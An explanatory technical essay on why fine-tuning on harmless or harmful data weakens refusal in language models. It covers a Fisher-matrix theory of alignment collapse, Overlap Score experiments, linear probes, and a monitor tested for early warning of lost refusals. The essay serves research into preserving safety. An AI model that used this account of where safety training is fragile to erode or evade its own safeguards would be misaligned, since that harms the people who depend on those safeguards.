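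Springer and colleagues' theory of alignment collapse uses this formula. The eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix F are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the model's safe responses change along it. Springer and colleagues define the sensitive subspace as the span of the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If a model had eight billion parameters and 1,000 sensitive directions, a random update would have only about one eight-millionth of its squared length in this subspace, so unrelated training ought to be almost harmless.

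Real updates aren't random, though. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on one task and then another, with no protection against forgetting the first. Nearly 10% of the squared length of the update lay along the steepest 0.06% of directions for the old task, more than 160 times the share expected by chance. The pattern held even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences.

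Peng and colleagues trace this to the network's layers. The weights that make the old task sensitive to a direction also push the new task's updates towards it. Suppose the second layer of a network multiplies one hidden number by 3 and another by 0.1. The old task's squared error then has 900 times as much curvature along the first number as along the second. Backpropagation multiplies the new task's error by the same weights, so an error of (1, 1) becomes a gradient of (3, 0.1) at the hidden layer, with 99.9% of its squared length along the first number.

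In the experiments, a first-order estimate captured little of the forgetting and sometimes predicted an improvement on the old task. A second-order estimate captured the initial rise in the old task's loss. Random changes to the weights caused negligible forgetting. Most of the tests used small image networks, and the proofs cover linear networks, so the 10% figure may not carry over to refusals in chat models. But the argument about shared layers doesn't depend on what the two tasks are.

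### The Alignment Instability Condition

Damage can also start when the task gradient avoids the sensitive subspace completely. Springer and colleagues describe this case with their Alignment Instability Condition. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning task at the start, H the matrix of second derivatives of the task loss, and P the projection onto the sensitive subspace. The condition has three parts:

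1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The task gradient has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The task gradient turns towards the subspace as the model moves, so ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ for some positive γ.

The vector Hg is the rate at which the task gradient changes along its own direction. If training takes infinitely small steps for a time t, the parameters move by

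−tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³.

The first term stays out of the sensitive subspace. The second moves into it by a distance proportional to t². The safety loss grows with the square of that distance, so it reaches about γ²t⁴/8.

A model with two parameters, x and y, shows the effect. Let the task loss be x + xy and the safety loss 50y², and start training at x = y = 0. The task gradient there is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is zero, so the two don't conflict. The safety loss is sensitive only to y, and the first step changes only x.

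But once x is negative, raising y lowers the task loss. Training therefore moves x to about −t and y to about t²/2, and the safety loss grows as 12.5t⁴.

| Training time t | y | Cosine between the gradients | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | −0.10 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.020 | −0.19 | 0.02 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16. If the task gradient had pointed partly along y from the start, doubling the time would have multiplied the loss by about 4. The cosine also becomes negative as soon as y moves, so measuring it again after that would reveal a conflict that was undetectable at the start.

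### How inevitable is the drift?

Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment structurally inevitable under their condition. This conclusion depends mostly on the third part of the condition, which they assume. If the task loss in the example were x instead of x + xy, the coupling would be zero and y would never change. Their experiments confirm that the eigenvalues of F fall off steeply, but they didn't measure γ in any language model because they considered the calculation too computationally demanding.

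The proof also has a gap. It derives a safety loss of order t⁴ but leaves an error term of order t³, which is larger when t is small and can therefore cancel the damage that the theorem predicts. This happens if the task loss stays the same but the safety loss becomes 50(y − x²/2)². The new safety loss has the same gradient and curvature at the starting point, so it meets all three parts of the condition with the same γ. But training now closely follows the curve y = x²/2, along which the safety loss is zero. At t = 0.2 the safety loss is about 0.000002 instead of 0.02, and it grows with the eighth power of time.

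The theory is also a weaker argument against gradient projection than Springer and colleagues suggest. They argue that drift will make a projection fail unless the developer keeps updating the protected subspace. In the original example, the sensitive direction never rotates, so removing the y component from every step would keep the safety loss at zero without any updating, though removing it from only the first step would achieve nothing. How often a projection needs updating therefore depends on how fast the subspace rotates in a real model, which the theorem doesn't establish.

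Real runs also don't look much like fourth-power growth for long. In Cao and colleagues' runs that ended with weakened refusal, compliance with harmful requests had typically risen by 9 points after 25 of 200 steps, compared with 22 points at the end. Allowing for the changing learning rate, those 25 steps made up about a fifth of the training, so fourth-power growth would predict about 0.2% of the final damage by then, instead of 41%. Compliance isn't the same as loss, and the theorem covers only the beginning of training. But if these runs had a fourth-power phase, it probably ended within the first few dozen steps.

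The example still shows that a zero inner product at the start can't guarantee safety later. The theory also identifies a quantity, Hg, that could indicate when that initial protection will fail.

### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues tested a simpler quantity, the Overlap Score vᵀFv. Here F is the Fisher information matrix, and v is the change fine-tuning made to a weight matrix, compressed by random projection. Apart from a factor of two, the score is the Fisher-weighted estimate of damage.

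They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Another model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. The gradient-matched Alpaca examples are the ones that He and colleagues selected using a different Llama model.

| Training data | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA |
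|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Random Alpaca examples | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| School mathematics | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| Gradient-matched Alpaca examples | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| Harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

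When all the weights were trained, the bad-advice datasets had Overlap Scores similar to those of the harmful answers, and the ordinary harmless datasets had much lower ones. But the scores didn't always match the damage. The gradient-matched Alpaca examples were among the most damaging harmless data, yet their scores didn't clearly differ from those of the ordinary datasets. School mathematics was in the low-overlap group but raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42.

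With LoRA, overlap had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new directions that a Fisher matrix from the original model doesn't describe well. Two LoRA runs on Llama left harmfulness at 1.10, slightly below the untuned model's 1.11, which seems inconsistent with their statement that all fine-tuning increased it.

The score grows with the square of the update's length, so a dataset can score higher just by moving the weights further. Dividing by the squared length, or comparing with a random update of equal length, would show whether direction matters. The score also requires the finished weight change, so a developer can compute it before testing the model on harmful requests but not before training. Because it measures only where the weights ended up, it can't show whether curvature coupling moved them there.

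### What changes before refusal fails

To look for the change inside their models, Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on each original chat model, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions. These probes are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

At the last token of the request, the probes separated the two kinds of request as well as before in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the last position before the answer, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusal had weakened, and to 87% in the others. The models could apparently still distinguish harmful requests, but this information had less influence on how the answer began. However, the probes show only what information the activations contain,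 not whether the model uses it.

The separation before the answer also changed early. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, it had fallen to a median of 50% after 25 steps, close to its final 45%, when compliance had risen less than half as much as it eventually would. In seven of the eight models, every run that later weakened refusal already had a lower separation at that point than every run that preserved refusal. The probe is therefore a promising early warning, but it ranks runs of the same model and doesn't give a threshold that works across models.

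Guo and colleagues found a related change in curvature. After training on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix in the final MLP layer was 11.2 times as high as before, compared with 1.2 times for science questions. A Fisher matrix computed at the start of training can therefore go out of date quickly.

They regard this sharpening as a cause of the lost refusals, but it could also be a result. Their Fisher matrix averages the products of gradients for written refusals, and those gradients grow as refusals become less likely. If the probability of a refusal's first token fell from 0.99 to 0.90, the error would rise from 0.01 to 0.10 and its square 100-fold. The ease of repair is better evidence that the model retains its knowledge of what to refuse. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0%. In one model, starting each response with an apology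 reduced them from 59.6% to 2.1%.

A small pre-registered experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 tested whether a monitor could give a warning in time. It trained a small transformer on an ordinary ability and a refusal behaviour, then on an unrelated task while the monitor tracked the model's gradients and activations. In all three main runs the monitor raised an alert at step 60. This was before refusal failed, at steps 210, 300 and 2,000, but after accuracy on the ordinary ability had dropped below 90%, between steps 10 and 20. The refusal gradient was about 300 times shorter than the gradient for the ability, which may explain why refusal weakened more slowly. In a control with a different vocabulary, the monitor also raised alerts in two runs where refusal never failed, although the model's internal preference for refusing had weakened by about a third. The experiment used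 a toy model and few runs, and it mostly shows that a monitor cannot give a useful warning of damage that happens before it can react.

### Reading safety scores beside capability

A model's harmfulness score can rise even when the model hasn't become more willing to help with harmful requests. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA and tested their accuracy, safety and coherence after each of five passes through the data. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, its harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. But the model had started to answer harmful requests with single letters, and the automatic judge labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

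For that reason, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is according to another language model, alongside safety. They also argue for choosing settings and checkpoints by accuracy on the task, since that's how developers usually choose them. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two passes and then fell, while accuracy on the task mostly kept rising. A test after one pass could therefore overstate how harmful the model a developer would release is.

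Different safety tests can give opposite results. After training on school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

Defences also need to be measured on both safety and accuracy. SafeLoRA projects a finished LoRA update onto a fixed safety subspace, which it derives from the difference between a model's base and aligned weights. With checkpoints chosen for accuracy, it raised one Qwen model's mathematics score from 72.8% to 79.1% and lowered harmfulness from 8.5% to 6.9%. On a larger Qwen model trained on science questions, it lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 75.9% and raised harmfulness from 5.7% to 9.7%.

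### What to remeasure, and how often

At each checkpoint, a developer should recompute the safety gradient, record its length and take its inner product with the optimizer's next update. The Fisher-weighted estimate for the total weight change since the start accounts for the damage that builds up through curvature, but the developer should recompute the Fisher matrix from time to time, or at least check that the old one still predicts changes in the model's responses.

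Estimating curvature coupling may take less computation than Springer and colleagues suggest, because it doesn't require the whole matrix H. The developer can compute the task gradient, take a tiny trial step against it, and compute the gradient again on the same examples. The first gradient minus the second, divided by the step size, is approximately Hg. In the two-parameter example, a trial step of 0.01 changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (1, −0.01), so Hg = (0, 1). Since F is 100 in the y direction, (Hg)ᵀF(Hg) is 100 and γ is 10, which correctly predicts a safety loss of 12.5t⁴. The estimate would be noisier in a language model, and nobody seems to have tested whether it predicts lost refusals.

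These measurements should be most frequent at the start, because much of the change in Cao and colleagues' models came within 25 steps. For a run of 200 steps, a reasonable schedule is to measure before training and after steps 1, 2, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200. This spacing also helps identify the kind of damage. Each doubling of training time multiplies the safety loss by about 4 if the update was in a sensitive direction from the start, and by about 16 if it drifted there. During warm-up, when the learning rate is still rising, the sum of the learning rates so far is a better measure of time than the number of steps.

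Longer runs also need later checks, because Guo and colleagues' LoRA model was still safe after 100 examples. These checks should happen at least once per pass through the data and whenever the data or the learning rate changes. Probes just before the answer take little enough compute to run at every checkpoint. Tests of refusal, task accuracy, general ability and coherence take more, so a developer might run them at fewer checkpoints, but always together and including on the checkpoint chosen for release.
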